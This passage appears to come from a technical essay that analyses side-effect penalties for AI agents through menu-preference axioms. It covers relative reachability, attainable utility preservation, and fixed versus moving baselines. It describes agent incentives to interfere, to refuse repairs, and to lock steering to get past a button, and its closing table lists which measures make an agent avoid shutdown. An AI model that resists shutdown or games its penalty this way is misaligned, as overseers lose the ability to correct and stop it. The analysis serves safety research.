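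In the example, the caps are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The taste for C gives 0 to every plan, so the robot ranks its menus by the other two tastes alone. The keys cannot compensate for the vase however much weight the designers give to C. Similarly, a robot that is about to be switched off has a cap of 0 on every task, so it is indifferent between all menus.

Chance events make the cap harder to apply. Krakovna and colleagues consider a visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten. Suppose the robot earns credit for a future task with the vase only if the vase is whole both in the robot's own world and in an imaginary one where the robot did nothing. If the visitor's behavior in the two worlds is independent, a robot that waits earns credit with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A robot that keeps the visitor out earns it with probability 0.9, so it has a reason to interfere. If the visitor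 does the same thing in both worlds, the probability is 0.9 whether the robot waits or interferes, and the incentive disappears. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing worlds in which the visitor behaves the same way, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

### All changes: when more options score worse

For the penalty on all changes, the corresponding identity is

−Σᵢ |wᵢ − bᵢ| = Σᵢ (2 min(wᵢ, bᵢ) − wᵢ − bᵢ).

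As the robot's options improve, each term rises while it is below the baseline, where it equals wᵢ − bᵢ, and falls above the baseline, where it equals bᵢ − wᵢ. Taking the keys adds a task to the robot's menu but worsens its score by 1/3, so monotonicity fails. If the baseline already gave every task its highest possible value, no gains would be possible, so the two penalties would be the same.

For each task, this formula adds a capped taste twice and subtracts an uncapped taste. Dekel and colleagues also used negative tastes, to describe people who want to avoid temptation. Here the negative tastes are meant to prevent the robot from gaining options its designers did not intend it to have.

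Axiom (1.5) also fails. Under this axiom, if adding some options to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu must make none either. After breaking the vase, the robot can only do B, so the penalty is 1/3. Adding A and C together leaves the penalty at 1/3, because regaining A removes one change and gaining C introduces another. But if the robot can already do A and B, the penalty is 0, and adding A and C raises it to 1/3 because only C is new.

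*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a paper on how people choose between menus, also allows a longer menu to be worse. Its main axiom identifies the kind of flexibility that is always beneficial. Under the penalty on all changes, adding an option cannot do harm if it leaves every task at or below its baseline value. For example, the robot can always regain the use of a vase it would have had by default.

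### A baseline that moves

These results hold for a fixed baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline changes after every action, so the robot no longer has a single ranking of menus.

Suppose the robot takes the keys and then has a chance to return them. Or suppose it breaks the vase, and a neighbor unexpectedly offers to repair it, but only if the robot accepts at once. The table compares the final penalty under a fixed baseline of (1, 1, 0) with the total of the two penalties under a moving baseline. Each cell gives the penalty on losses first, then the penalty on all changes.

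| What the robot does | Fixed baseline, at the end | Moving baseline, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Waits twice | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Takes the keys and keeps them | 0 and 1/3 | 0 and 1/3 |
| Takes the keys and returns them | 0 and 0 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Breaks the vase and refuses the repair | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| Breaks the vase and accepts the repair | 0 and 0 | 1/3 and 2/3 |

With a moving baseline, returning the keys counts as a loss, because the robot could now have kept them. Waiting twice leaves the robot with the same menu as taking the keys and returning them, but the total penalties differ, so no ranking of final menus can produce them. The penalty on losses still follows Kreps's formula at each step, but the caps change. While the robot holds the keys, the cap on C is 1. Once the vase is broken, the cap on A is 0, so the penalty on losses gives the robot no reason to accept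 the repair, while the penalty on all changes gives it a reason to refuse.

If nothing changes unless the robot acts, the penalty on all changes with a moving baseline adds up every change along the way. Turner and colleagues describe their method as penalizing the distance the agent travels through its attainable values. With a fixed baseline, the penalty depends only on how far the robot ends up from where it would have been, so the robot can reduce the penalty by turning back.

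The side-effect penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines a moving baseline with a penalty on losses only. It is meant to penalize only harmful changes and to give no penalty for doing nothing. In the example, the robot would incur no penalty for taking the keys but would incur one for giving them back.

Vika gives a more dangerous version of the example in which an open door lets in the wind. A car has accelerated toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Doing nothing now means driving on, so the penalty gives the car no reason to brake.

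A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, since it can reward the robot for undoing its own task. For the vase on the conveyor belt, the baseline values are (0, 1, 0) and the robot's values after the rescue are (1, 1, 0), so the penalty on all changes stays at 1/3 until the vase breaks.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the robot for as long as the task remains done. If the robot receives a reward of r at every step while the vase is safe, and the penalty has weight λ, it will leave the vase alone when r > λ/3. Krakovna also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the robot receives a reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline.

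The moving baseline changes the robot's ranking as it acts, so the robot, like Strotz's planner, can also want to restrict what it will do later. For example, one robot locked its steering to get past a button. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* argues that it makes little practical difference to avoid the inconsistency by treating "steering locked" as an ordinary state of the world and having the robot maximize its total reward. The robot no longer wants to change its later choices, but it can still move into a state where some of them are unavailable.

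### The measures side by side

The robot's valuation of the human's menu in the off-switch game and Heitzig and Potham's measure of one person's power are sure to satisfy Kreps's axioms only if people never make mistakes. For the diner who often picked the wrong dish, expanding the menu from one dish to sixteen didn't change its value, but adding the same dishes to a menu of four lowered its value, which violates both monotonicity and (1.5).

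In the table, "monotone" and "axiom (1.5)" refer to the menus of the party whose options the measure counts. The entries for the two penalties assume that the baseline stays fixed when the robot compares its menus. Their shutdown entries also assume that doing nothing leads to shutdown.

| Measure | Whose options | Whose uncertainty | Baseline needed | Monotone | Axiom (1.5) | Attitude to shutdown |
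|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps's formula, used as an objective | The agent's | The agent's, about its later tastes | No | Yes | Yes | Avoids it |
| Deferring in the off-switch game | The human's | The robot's, about what the human wants | No | Yes, if the human never errs | Yes, if the human never errs | Accepts it while unsure enough of its plan |
| POWER | The agent's | An observer's, about the agent's goal | No | Yes | Yes | Most goals favor avoiding it |
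| Inclusion | The agent's | An observer's, about the agent's goal | No | Yes, but many menus are unranked | Yes | A random agent is more likely to avoid it |
| Relative reachability | The agent's | The designers', about later tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indifferent, so the task decides |
| Attainable utility preservation | The agent's | The designers', about the right goal | Yes | No | No | Accepts it if the penalty outweighs the task |
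| Human power | Other people's | The robot's, about people's goals | No | Yes, if people never err | Yes, if people never err | Accepts it unless people would lose power overall |
| Written approval rules | The user's | The developers', about what users will want | No | Does not rank menus | Does not rank menus | Depends on training |
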